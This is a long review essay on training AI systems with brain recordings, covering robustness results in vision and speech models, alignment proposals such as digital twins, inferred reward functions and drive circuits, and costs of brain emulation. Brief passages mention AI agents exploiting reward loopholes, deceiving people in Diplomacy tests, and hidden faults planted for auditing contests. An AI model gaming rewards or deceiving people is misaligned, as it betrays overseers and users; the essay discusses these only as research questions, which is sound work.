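In *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019), networks trained to match similarities in monkey V1 classified new images more accurately and coped better with wrong labels in their training data. But random data with the same statistics as the monkey responses gave similar results. Nassar and colleagues (2020) used only one statistical property of neural activity, its spectrum, which describes how variation is spread over independent patterns. According to *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), matching this spectrum was enough to make networks more robust to adversarial changes. The 2022 paper also used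 recordings, with a different measure of similarity from the 2019 study, and reports better accuracy than that study as well as better adversarial robustness. These results are compatible, since a general property of neural activity and the details of the recordings could each provide part of the benefit.

The clearest correction concerns the mouse experiment. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, noticed that the mouse similarities closely followed a much simpler quantity, the similarity of the images pixel by pixel. The correlation was 0.83. They kept the loss that Li and colleagues had used but replaced the mouse data with a rule:

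- If the pixel similarity of two images is above 0.8, the target is 1.
- If it is below −0.8, the target is −1.
- Otherwise, the target is 0.

This rule pushes the network to give nearly identical images nearly identical representations and to treat all other pairs as unrelated. It protected the network as well as the mouse data did against random noise and against an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network. It also helped against adversarial images made for another network. Neither the rule nor the mouse data protected against SimBA, an attack that alters an image step by step and keeps whatever lowers the network's confidence.

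Using the pixel similarities without the thresholds worked less well, helping against noise but not against adversarial images made for another network. Attias and colleagues also found that their networks rely more on the coarse structure of an image and less on fine detail, as earlier work had found for networks trained with mouse data. That would explain why both kinds of network resist speckle, which is mostly fine detail.

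The recordings were still useful, because without them nobody would have looked for this rule. But once researchers understood what the mouse data contributed, they no longer needed it. This may not be true of the monkey results. Safarani and colleagues found that their network emphasises edges and the outlines of central objects, which a preference for coarse structure did not fully explain. A pixel rule is also unlikely to reproduce what IT contributes, because IT neurons respond similarly to an object even when it has moved and most of its pixels have changed.

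More recent work has questioned whether robustness is linked to resemblance to the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from monkey IT and the area before it, V4. These networks were no more similar to the monkeys' neurons than ordinary networks were, although adversarial training had made them much less similar to ordinary networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) similarly concludes that robust networks do not necessarily sort objects into categories as people do. Hearing may be different, since the 2026 paper cites work in which adversarial robustness made networks substantially better at predicting the human auditory cortex.

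These comparisons show that a network can become robust without becoming brain-like, but they do not test the claim behind neural training, that making a network more brain-like makes it more robust. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) poses a greater problem for that claim. It suggests that adversarially trained networks may already match the robustness of neurons in monkey IT. If so, a network that copied those neurons perfectly would be no harder to fool than networks engineers can already train. The robustness of human vision would then have to come from somewhere else, such as the way later areas combine the neurons' signals.

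### Digital twins as teachers

In both V1 studies, the network learned mostly from a model of the neurons rather than from the neurons themselves. These models are similar to the digital twin of mouse visual cortex but simpler, and they help in two ways.

The predictive model removes noise from the recordings. Li and colleagues showed the mouse 100 of their photographs ten times each to estimate reliably how similar its brain responses to them were. Similarities calculated from single showings correlated with this estimate at 0.39, while those from the predictive model correlated at 0.73. The model also separates the response to the image from the effects of running and eye movements. A classifier trained on similarities from the raw recordings was much less robust than one trained on similarities from the model.

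Models can also predict responses to images that no animal has seen. The monkeys in the second study viewed about 24,000 images, but Safarani and colleagues used their model to predict responses to all 100,000 images in the classifier's training set. The network could then learn both tasks from the same images. The researchers think this, together with the removal of noise, explains why predicted responses raised the robustness score to 118 per cent and real ones only to 109 per cent.

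A twin can produce any number of responses, but all its information about the brain comes from the original recordings. Where the recordings contain little information, the twin's predictions depend on the design of the model, and a network trained on those predictions will copy the twin's mistakes. In the pixel result, the correlation of 0.83 was with similarities from the predictive model, so some of the resemblance to pixels may come from the model rather than the mouse.

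Safarani and colleagues also tested how well robustness can pass from a teacher to a student when the teacher is an artificial network. They made the early layers of one network robust by training them on distorted images, then used those layers as the teacher in place of the monkey's brain. A second network saw only clean images and learned to predict the teacher's responses to them. It became almost as robust as the teacher on most distortions. The method can therefore transfer more robustness than it did from the monkey data. Either the responses of 458 V1 neurons contain less of it, or the model of those neurons failed to capture it. The comparison favors the artificial teacher, though, because it was trained on the same distortions used in the test.

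### Brain-tuning of speech models

Researchers working on language usually take a trained model and train it a little further on brain scans, a method called brain-tuning. Schwartz and colleagues did this in 2019 with BERT, a text model, using scans of people reading a chapter of a book. The most thorough tests since then have used speech models, which take audio as input.

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used fMRI scans of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from a radio programme. They started with three speech models of about 90 million parameters: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound. For each person, they trained a separate copy of each model to predict the activity of 30,000 to 50,000 voxels from the sound. They used only L_neural at this stage, whereas the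 vision studies also used a task loss.

The brain-tuned versions of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT predicted new scans of language areas about 30 per cent better than the originals. Whisper did not improve significantly. The researchers also removed from each model's activity everything that simple features of the sound could predict, such as pitch content or groups of speech sounds, and tested the models again. This reduced accuracy less in all three brain-tuned models than in the originals, which suggests that the tuned models relied less on the sound alone to predict these areas.

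More importantly for AI, brain-tuning also improved the models on five of the six other tasks tested, including speech recognition, identifying spoken commands and working out what action a speaker wants. The exception was emotion recognition, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. A brain-tuned HuBERT came close to the performance of an untuned version with more than three times as many parameters. Whisper improved the most, partly because the untuned version often did little better than guessing on these tests.

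The controls rule out some simple explanations:

| What the model learned from | Effect on the tasks |
|---|---|
| Scans matched to the wrong parts of the stories | Worse than no extra training |
| The sound of the stories, without scans | Almost no change |
| Internal activity of a larger speech model | Usually a smaller gain than from scans |
| Internal activity of Llama 2, a text model | A slightly larger gain than from scans on two tasks |

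Brain-tuning helped only when it used the correct scans. But Llama 2 provided an equally good signal for the two tasks on which brain-tuning had helped most.

Moussa and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that brain-tuning teaches a model about meaning, because a text model contains a lot of information about meaning and little about sound. The two tasks are an odd test of this, since neither obviously requires understanding. In one, the model has to identify which speech sounds occur in a clip. In the other, it has to identify which of three sets of test sentences the clip comes from, such as a set meant to bring out differences in accent. Most of the tests also averaged the scores of simple classifiers trained on each layer of the model. These scores show that the information became easier to read out, but not that a finished product would work better.

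In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) then trained one model on recordings from three people at once, using the participants who had listened the longest, about 16 hours each. They updated less than one per cent of the model's parameters. The tuned model needed only about a fifth as much data from a new person to predict that person's brain activity as well as the original model did. With all the data, its predictions were up to 50 per cent better than the original's. It also outperformed the original on 16 people from another study who had listened to a different story.

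On the same two speech tasks, performance rose as the researchers added brain data and never fell below the original model's. With the full dataset, it matched the performance of a model trained on Llama 2's internal activity, so a signal that requires no scanner did equally well, as the pixel rule did in vision.

Later studies have mostly tried to predict the brain more accurately, as the title of *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) indicates. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) is the most informative about what models learn from brain-tuning. ECoG records electrical activity through electrodes on the surface of the brain and is far faster than fMRI. Language models tuned on fMRI also became better at predicting ECoG, so they must have learned something about how the brain responds to language, not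 just how blood flow behaves. This is useful for neuroscience, but it does not show that the models became better at using language.

### How much recording would be enough

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* includes both approaches among its proposals. One is to build digital twins of sensory systems, work out what makes them robust and put that into AI systems. The other is to fine-tune AI systems directly on brain data. Both depend on having enough recordings, and the experiments so far have used very little:

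| Study | Recordings | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 recordings of about 8,000 mouse neurons | 7 hours |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458 monkey neurons over 32 sessions | 16 hours |
| Moussa and colleagues | fMRI of one person for each model | 6.4 hours |
| Moussa and Toneva | fMRI of three people | 48 hours |

The lengths for the two vision studies are calculated from the number of images and how long each stayed on the screen. Much larger mouse datasets now exist. The OmniMouse recordings are roughly 50 to 100 times as long as those in the 2019 mouse experiment. Human datasets have grown less. Moussa and Toneva used what they describe as the public fMRI dataset with the most data per participant, at 16 hours. By comparison, Whisper was originally trained on 680,000 hours of speech.

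To estimate how much recording a robust model would need, researchers would have to measure how robustness rises with the amount of data. The vision experiments give only conflicting hints. Safarani and colleagues found that the networks that predicted V1 best also tended to be the most robust, so more accurate recordings might help. But Li and colleagues got qualitatively the same result with one recording as with eight, and Attias and colleagues obtained a worthwhile improvement using similarities between just 100 images. If mouse V1 helps only by supplying a simple rule about similar images, a small sample is enough to convey that rule, and a hundred times more V1 data would add little. Recordings from IT or other late areas would be a better use of the effort, because no one has a simple substitute for them.

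The case for more data is stronger with speech. Performance on the two tasks was still rising when Moussa and Toneva had used all their scans, and models tuned on several people outperformed models tuned on one person only after more than six hours of stories. However, Moussa and colleagues found that larger speech models benefited less from the same amount of brain data. A larger model has already learned more from sound or text, so the scans add less.

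These results are discouraging for improving the most capable AI systems with brain data. The speech models in these experiments are tiny compared with current language models, and the vision networks classified small pictures. The studies don't suggest that any company has trained a leading AI model on brain data, and on present evidence a company would have little reason to. Adversarial training improves robustness more than training on mouse recordings does, and training a speech model on a text model's internal activity helps as much as training it on 48 hours of brain scans.

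## Whether brain data could help to align AI

Researchers could train AI on brain data to improve its alignment as well as its performance. An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what people want, including in situations its developers did not foresee. If a system has the wrong goals, it is more dangerous when it is more capable, so a method could be worth using for alignment even if it didn't improve performance.

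People who want to use brain data to align AI hope for three things. The first is AI that perceives the world as people do, and so makes mistakes they can anticipate. The second is AI that has learned human motives, such as concern for others. The third is AI whose workings engineers can check against a system they already understand. Achieving one would not bring the others. For example, a con artist perceives the world much as his victims do but has very different motives.

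Most of the proposals below come from *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which Mineault and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025:

| Proposal | Data | What researchers would extract | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied digital twins | Neural recordings, behaviour and body measurements | A simulated brain in a simulated body | An agent with human caution and values |
| Loss functions | Neural recordings and behaviour | The objectives that shape the brain's learning | AI trained towards human-like goals |
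| Neural supervision | Recordings of people making decisions | A record of how they decided | AI that reasons as people do |
| Circuits for drives | Wiring maps of deep brain regions | The rules that generate drives and social feelings | AI with built-in concern for others |
| The Enigma Project | Recordings of neurons, with what animals see and do | Principles of perception and decision-making | More robust and interpretable AI |

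### Perceiving as people do

An image classifier may label a cow on sand as a camel because it relies too much on the background. Mineault and colleagues call mistakes that no person would make "alien errors". A network trained to match brain responses might give more weight to the animal and less to the sand.

This hope has the most experimental support, since recordings have already made small vision networks somewhat more robust. Its weakest assumption is that the signal has to come from a brain. In one alternative, people judge which two of three pictures are most alike. Researchers fit a teacher model to these judgements, use it to produce many more, and train a vision network on the results. Networks trained this way perform better on unfamiliar kinds of image. In another, people click on the parts of a picture that matter. A network trained to emphasise those parts resists some adversarial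 changes better, and its activity matches neurons in monkey IT more closely, even though its training used no brain recordings.

To test whether brain recordings add anything beyond human judgements, researchers could spend the same amount on collecting each, using recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They could then train identical networks on the two datasets and count the errors in new scenes that people wouldn't make. Even if the recordings clearly led to fewer of these errors, they would not change the system's goals.

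### Copying a whole agent

An embodied digital twin would imitate behaviour as well as perception. Researchers would train a network to predict an animal's or person's next neural activity and movements from the preceding ones. They would then connect the network to a simulated body and train it further in a virtual world. Unlike the twin of the mouse visual cortex, the embodied twin would generate its own behaviour.

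The argument that brain data could make AI safer comes from work on brain emulation. Bostrom argued in 2014 that people could understand an emulation by analogy with themselves, and that it would inherit human values. Mineault and colleagues note that it could also inherit aggression and a desire for power. But they argue that such a system need only be safer than the alternatives, and that researchers should copy selectively, keeping traits such as cooperation and leaving out harmful ones. Selective copying would be hard with a digital twin, which learns whatever helps it predict the recordings. To remove cruelty, researchers would have to know which parts of the network produce it, and they cannot learn this from the accuracy of the twin's predictions.

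The weakest premise is that brain data makes safe behaviour more likely than behavioural data alone would. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings, a body and measured wiring could each rule out some unsafe systems, but they present this as an assumption to examine. One experiment they cite gives a reason to doubt it. Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated rat's body as real rats move, and the network's activity came to resemble activity in the rats' own movement circuits. Training a network to imitate behaviour therefore produced some of the similarity that brain data is meant to provide.

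The available recordings are also a poor basis for a digital twin of a human brain. Mineault and colleagues estimate that open archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural data. Electrode recordings from people with epilepsy make up the largest share, while single-neuron data come mostly from zebrafish and mice.

A twin may also fail in situations that its training data did not include, as self-driving cars sometimes do in rare traffic conditions. Developers could fill the gaps by training it in a virtual world with rewards for good behaviour. But they would then have to choose the rewards, which is the problem they hoped the brain data would solve.

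Success is also hard to judge, because even a good twin will not repeat an animal's exact movements for long. Mineault and colleagues discuss an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal passes if observers cannot distinguish its behaviour from a real animal's. This test could easily miss a rare but dangerous response.

A direct test of the premise would use two virtual rats with identical bodies, each controlled by a neural network. One network would learn from behaviour alone, and the other from the same behaviour plus neural recordings. Researchers would then compare both virtual rats with real rats in situations missing from the training data, such as meeting a new predator or competing for food.

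### Inferring the brain's loss functions

Researchers could try to identify the objectives that shape the brain's learning and train AI on those, instead of copying the brain's activity. A common method is to train networks with different loss functions, compare their internal activity with brain recordings, and treat the loss function of the best-matching network as a clue to the brain's objective.

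The weakest step is identifying the objective, because many objectives fit the data about equally well. Mineault and colleagues examined Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how closely they match brain data, and found that scores on nine visual datasets had hardly changed in six years. They also cite a comparison of two language networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate from German to English. Both were equally good at predicting how the brains of people who spoke only English responded to podcasts. Those listeners were not translating German, but both networks had learned features of language that were enough to predict the responses accurately.

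Rewards are closer to values than visual or linguistic objectives are. Neuroscientists have good evidence that many dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, which the standard theory writes as

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received now, V is the future reward the animal expects from a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Unexpected juice makes δ positive, and the absence of expected juice makes it negative.

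Recordings of these neurons reveal δ, but an AI designer needs the rule that determines r. If a dog's dopamine neurons fire when its owner comes home, the cause could be affection or expecting food. This is harder to resolve because brain recordings cover perception much better than motivation. The largest mouse recordings come from near the brain's surface, while many of the circuits for basic drives lie deeper.

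The brain's rewards also differ from the fixed score that programmers usually give an artificial agent. They combine several needs, change with age, and often shrink as a need is met. Suppose that thirst equals the square of the gap between the body's water level and its target, and that reward is the reduction in thirst. If the gap is 2 and each glass of water raises the level by 1, the first glass cuts thirst from 4 to 1 and gives a reward of 3. The second gives a reward of 1, and the third overshoots the target and gives −1.

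Mineault and colleagues argue that a reward of this kind could restrain the AI in Bostrom's thought experiment that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. The AI would gain less and less from each additional clip. But it might still take drastic steps to make sure it never ran short of clips, so a reward that levels off is not enough for safety.

Many human values are also learned from other people, so a complete list of inborn human rewards would omit much of what people acquire from their culture. Songbirds provide a simple example of a learned standard. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons later signal whether its own singing is better or worse than expected.

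Strong evidence supports dopamine's role in learning, but using an inferred reward function to make AI safer is still a proposal. Researchers could test it by inferring a mouse's rewards from one set of experiments and using them to predict its choices in new conflicts, such as between food and company. They could then train some artificial agents on the inferred rewards and others on hand-written ones, and compare how often each group exploits loopholes.

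### Circuits for drives and social feelings

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants neuroscientists to study how the brain calculates reward. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he separates regions that run large learning algorithms, such as the cortex, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain many specialised circuits. He also discusses this distinction, between "learning" and "steering" systems, in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*.

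His plan is to map the steering circuits, work out how they produce drives such as compassion, and build similar drives into an AI that learns the way the brain does. He worries that engineers might find out how to build a brain-like learner before anyone knows how to make it care about people, because nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions.

Byrnes expects connectomes to help more with steering than with learning. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, much like the weights of a trained network, and gives only indirect evidence of the learning rule. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of circuits with specific functions, so their wiring should be more informative. This specialization also makes selective copying more plausible, because researchers might find separate circuits for care and aggression.

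The weakest step in the plan is inferring function from wiring. Byrnes accepts that researchers would still need follow-up experiments, and would like the maps to include neuropeptides and their receptors. In the worm, some pairs of neurons seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, so a wiring map alone could miss part of how a drive works. He also suspects that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, in which case mouse circuits would not be enough.

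The plan also depends on what kind of AI becomes powerful. In 2023, Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could radically change the world. Their rapid progress since then makes that less likely. Developers do train language models with rewards, but a circuit that responds to a face or a cry has no obvious equivalent in a system that reads text.

A first test could use a social drive in mice, since neuroscientists have begun to trace the brain areas that regulate social needs. Researchers would derive a rule from the wiring and use it to predict what happens when they silence parts of the circuit. If the predictions held, the researchers would build the rule into artificial agents and see whether the agents help one another even when cheating would bring a larger reward. Agents given a scrambled version of the rule would serve as a control.

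### Supervising a model's reasoning

AI developers sometimes use *process supervision*, which rewards a model for each sound step of its reasoning as well as for the answer. Mineault and colleagues propose using brain activity as a record of the steps in human reasoning. For example, a language model could generate hidden tokens that match the brain activity of a person working on the same problem, and then use them to write its answer.

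Brain data might help to align AI when the same behaviour can come from different motives. Suppose two people return a lost wallet, one out of honesty and the other because someone is watching. A model trained only on their actions receives the same example twice. If scans distinguished the two motives, developers could train the model on the honest one.

The least reliable step in using brain scans to align AI is interpreting them. To find a pattern that indicates honesty, researchers would have to observe people who think they are alone. But their behavior in that experiment would already provide much of the missing information.

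The evidence so far is discouraging. Mineault and colleagues cite one attempt to train language models on fMRI scans of people making moral decisions. It showed no benefit, though they suggest the dataset may have been too small.

The case for neural data also depends on how its cost compares with that of behavioural data. Mineault and colleagues compare the two in bits of information per second. They cite estimates of 39 bits a second for speech and at most 10 for many other kinds of behaviour. In the studies they list, electrodes implanted in the brain reached about 7 to 13 bits a second, and fMRI reached 3 to 7 at a much higher running cost. A thin electrode array reached 45 when decoding images, but experimenters had not yet used it in people. These rates measure how quickly a device can recover something like an intended word or a picture on a screen, not how much it can reveal about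 a person's motives.

Mineault and colleagues recommend recording each person for more than ten hours, preferably during games that involve cooperation or ethical choices. *Diplomacy*, in which players negotiate and often betray one another, would make a good test. Researchers could train one copy of a language model on players' moves and stated reasons, a second on the same data plus the players' brain recordings, and a third on the same data with the recordings matched to the wrong moves. The recordings would be useful for alignment only if the second copy deceived people less than the other two in new situations.

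### The Enigma Project and checkable AI

Andreas Tolias, one of Mineault's co-authors, co-leads the Enigma Project at Stanford University. *The Enigma Project* describes the project's goal as a foundation model of the brain. The team trains transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simultaneous records of what animals see, how their neurons respond and what they do. Each model has about a billion parameters.

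Tolias wants to use what the team learns to improve AI. His Stanford University staff profile, *Andreas Tolias*, lists AI that is "smarter, more robust, trustworthy, and efficient" among his aims, and his Simons Foundation profile, also titled *Andreas Tolias*, adds that it should be "inherently interpretable". His research focuses on perception and decision-making, so it is more directly relevant to robustness and interpretability than to human motives.

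The weakest step in the case for interpretability is going from a model that predicts the brain to one that people understand. A transformer with a billion parameters is hard to interpret, so engineers who compared an AI system with it could learn that the two behave alike without learning why. As with the mouse twin, accurate predictions would not show that the transformer works as the brain does.

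A brain model is far easier to study than a brain, since researchers can run any number of experiments on it. Researchers have used digital twins of the mouse visual cortex to make predictions about visual neurons, which experiments in living mice then confirmed. This work has improved our understanding of vision, but nobody has shown that it makes an AI system easier to check.

An auditing contest could test whether brain-based AI systems are easier to interpret than conventional ones. One team would build a system of each kind, equal in ability, and hide the same fault in both, such as ignoring pedestrians who carry a certain object. Independent investigators would then search for the fault without knowing what it was. If they found it faster and more reliably in the brain-based system, that would be some evidence that such systems are easier to interpret.

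### Speeding up AI by accident

Smarter and more efficient AI is not necessarily safer, and discoveries about the brain could help developers build dangerous systems sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes this objection to emulation research. It argues that a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but a project is much more likely to solve only part of the problem. Partial success could give AI developers useful ideas without providing an emulation to make the technology safer.

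Byrnes agrees with much of this. He thinks that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build a brain-like AI, and that someone would probably do so before anyone emulated a brain. He therefore hopes that neuroscientists will take longer to work out the cortex's learning algorithms, so that there is more time for safety research.

His answer is differential development, or favouring research that helps safety more than it helps capability. In a reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a commenter who appears to be Byrnes mostly accepts the objection but makes an exception for whole-brain connectomics. Mineault and colleagues apply a similar rule, preferring proposals that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. The two approaches can conflict in practice, since Enigma's search for the algorithms of perception and cognition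 could easily be research that Byrnes wants to delay. He admits that such forecasts are very uncertain and hopes only to do better than chance.

Another reply is that the acceleration would be tiny. A rough estimate from 2026, in an appendix written mostly by an AI model, is that an extra $100 million for emulation research would make advanced AI arrive about 0.8 days sooner for each year that it is away. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. The 0.8 days comes from assuming that neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of AI progress and that the money equals 7 per cent of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, which multiply to 0.21 per cent.

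The 3 per cent figure is a judgement based partly on how few recent advances in AI came from neuroscience. The calculation also treats all relevant neuroscience spending as equally useful to AI, but a project designed to extract the brain's algorithms would presumably speed up AI more than one that maps the hypothalamus. An average can also easily obscure the main danger, which is an unlikely breakthrough.

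If neuroscience contributes so little to AI capabilities, it may contribute equally little to AI safety. Supporters of differential development need a reason to expect otherwise, and one possibility is that the circuits behind human compassion exist only in brains, whereas engineers can discover learning algorithms without studying brains. But language models already learn a great deal about human values from text, so brain data would have to add something that text does not provide.

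## Costs and dates for a mouse or human emulation

Progress towards brain emulation varies widely between species. The table below follows Zanichelli and colleagues' survey of September 2025, with later results marked by year. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest mouse and human simulations.

| Animal and neurons | Recording | Wiring | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 300 | About half the neurons, for 16 minutes at a time | About ten complete maps | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
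| Larval zebrafish, 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Whole brain imaged but not fully proofread; preliminary data from a recorded fish (2026) | Single circuits, such as the one that controls eye position |
| Fly, 140,000 | Whole brain up to 28 times a second, but too coarsely to separate single neurons | Female brain, male brain and nerve cord; female brain and nerve cord (2026) | Whole brain; brain and nerve cord in a simulated body (2026) |
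| Mouse, 70 million | About 1 million neurons near the surface, twice a second | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | Whole cortex as 9 million neurons, with estimated wiring (late 2025) |
| Human, 86 billion | Tiny samples from patients | 1 mm³, with 104 neurons fully proofread | 86 billion neurons, with wiring inferred from MRI (2026) |

No species has both a finished wiring map and recordings of nearly all its neurons. The fly has the best maps, but air-filled tubes in its brain scatter light and make single cells hard to record. The larval zebrafish is transparent and much easier to record, but its map is unfinished. Schons expected the full connectome of the ZAPBench fish in 2026, which would give researchers both a map and recordings for most of a vertebrate's brain.

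### The worm after forty years

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still have no emulation, in large part because a moving worm is hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, according to Schons, and no software can follow all the shapes its body takes.

The most complete worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. It divides 136 neurons into pieces less than 2 micrometres long and gives them 14 types of ion channel. The modellers checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings and based the others on neurons with similar functions. They then used a program to search for synaptic strengths that reproduced the correlations between neurons' activity in calcium recordings. The neurons drive a simulated body with 96 muscles and receive feedback from its surroundings.

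BAAIWorm's simulated worm follows a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag. Removing its synapses or gap junctions disrupts this movement, so the network contributes to it. But only a control with rewired connections could show whether the worm's particular wiring matters. The close match to calcium recordings is weak evidence, because the program fitted the synapses to produce that match. BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, so it fails the survey's minimum conditions for an emulation.

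Better worm models would need far more data. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms to forecast neural activity, and the forecasts were accurate for about 14 seconds (20 steps of 0.7 seconds). Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolated from how the error fell with more data and estimate that forecasting about two minutes (180 steps) would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

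### From a fly to a mouse to a human

The multiples in this table compare each brain with the next smaller one:

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million (× 500) | 86 billion (× 1,200) |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | about 440 mm³ (× 11,000) | 1.2 million mm³ (× 2,700) |
| Images at 10 nanometres | 80 terabytes | about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes |
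| Scanning time on one electron microscope | 7.6 years | 100 years | 270,000 years |
| Measurements per second to record every neuron | 28 million | 14 billion | 17 trillion |
| Connectome, if software does nearly all the proofreading | a few hundred thousand dollars | a few hundred million dollars | about $100 billion |

A mouse brain has about 22 times as much tissue per neuron as a fly brain, so volume is a better guide to scanning cost than the number of neurons. The survey's technical report gives the mouse brain about 5,000 times the volume of the fly brain, while its summary gives about 10,000 times. The summary's ratio fits the fly brain's volume of 0.04 mm³. The lower ratio would fit a brain of 0.08 mm³, which is the volume of a zebrafish larva's.

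The scanning times are rough. The fly figure is for the male's brain and nerve cord, which seven microscopes scanned in 13 months using a slow but very fine method. The mouse figure is a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, and assumes 20 microscopes running for about five years. That is optimistic compared with MICrONS, where five microscopes took six months to scan roughly one cubic millimetre. At that speed, a mouse brain would take about 1,100 microscope-years.

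The human figure is Wellcome's mouse estimate scaled up by brain volume. Twenty microscopes would need more than 13,000 years to scan a human brain, and finishing in five years would take about 54,000 microscopes.

Recording living neurons is harder to scale than scanning, because nobody can slice a living brain to reach the deep cells. The largest mouse recordings take about 2 million measurements a second, roughly 1/7,000 of what the whole brain would require. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose using small animals to learn how structure determines function, then applying that to predict how unrecorded mouse neurons behave. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

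### The price of proofreading a mouse

Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, that human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. The proofreading estimate comes to $100–300 per neuron, which may have been too low, since Schons puts the current cost for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron. Proofreading a large mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more, compared with less than half an hour for a fly neuron.

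Automated tracing has changed this estimate more than any other. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognise realistic neuron shapes. Before joining two fragments, it scores how plausible the resulting branches, curves and proportions would be, and it rejects implausible joins. According to Schons, this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, to one hour for every 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue.

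At that rate, a mouse brain would need about 6.5 million hours of proofreading. Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million, or $13–40 an hour, so the two figures are consistent. Proofreading would then cost about as much as imaging. But nobody has tested this on a whole mouse brain, where tracing a long axon can fail at many more places than in a small block.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make tracing easier with neuron barcoding, which gives each neuron its own colour under a light microscope. Schons argues that these advances, together with expansion microscopy, could make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure is easier to defend unless imaging with light microscopes turns out to be much cheaper,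 because Wellcome estimates that imaging alone would cost $200–300 million.

Current projects still cover far less than a whole mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN CONNECTS programme, which started in 2023, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. MICrONS remains the largest densely reconstructed mouse volume in the survey, and most of its axons still need correction.

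### Why memory may run out first

To estimate the computing power for an emulation, modellers count the operations and memory needed for one neuron and its synapses, then multiply by the number of neurons. Without its synapses, an integrate-and-fire neuron needs at most about 40,000 operations per simulated second. The synapses need more computation, because the program has to look up a weight and add it to the neuron's input every time a spike arrives. A neuron with 8,000 synapses whose inputs fire four times a second receives 32,000 spikes a second. More realistic synapses also need calculations between spikes.

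Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For the whole brain, this comes to about 10^14 operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip, can run that many operations but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to eight chips to hold it.

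Even this estimate leaves only 2 to 4 bytes per synapse if each neuron has 8,000 synapses. Recording which of 70 million neurons a synapse connects to takes more than three bytes, and storing its strength or delay takes additional memory. A mouse model with individually measured synapses could therefore need several times as much memory as estimated.

Estimates of the arithmetic vary more. Schons estimates that a mouse emulation needs 5 to 10 × 10^15 operations a second, 50 to 100 times the survey's figure, but the same amount of memory. He may be assuming more detailed neurons. For a human, he estimates about 10^19 operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of memory. He expects this to take 20,000 graphics chips.

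Moving the data is also slow. Each spike affects thousands of neurons whose data are scattered across memory, and a processor can spend more time fetching connection weights than adding them. When a model is split across chips, the chips must also send spikes to one another. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, mainly because the chips had to wait for one another's messages.

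### A human-sized model without a human connectome

CerebroSim, released by Feng and colleagues in September 2026, simulates 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It sustained 24 × 10^15 operations a second, only about 1 per cent of the processors' theoretical peak. Messages between processes averaged 357 bytes, but the network is efficient only with messages of several thousand bytes. Much of the engineering therefore went into bundling spikes and sending them early, using the natural delay before a spike reaches its target.

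Most of the wiring in Feng and colleagues' model is invented rather than measured. They divided the brain into 19,968 blocks and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter, as measured by MRI. They used a second type of MRI, which tracks how water moves along nerve fibres, to estimate the probability that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another. Inside each block, they used a generic circuit of integrate-and-fire neurons and drew the strengths and delays of synapses at random. Even if the scans gave a separate number for every pair of blocks, they would provide only about 400 million numbers, or one for every 250,000 synapses.

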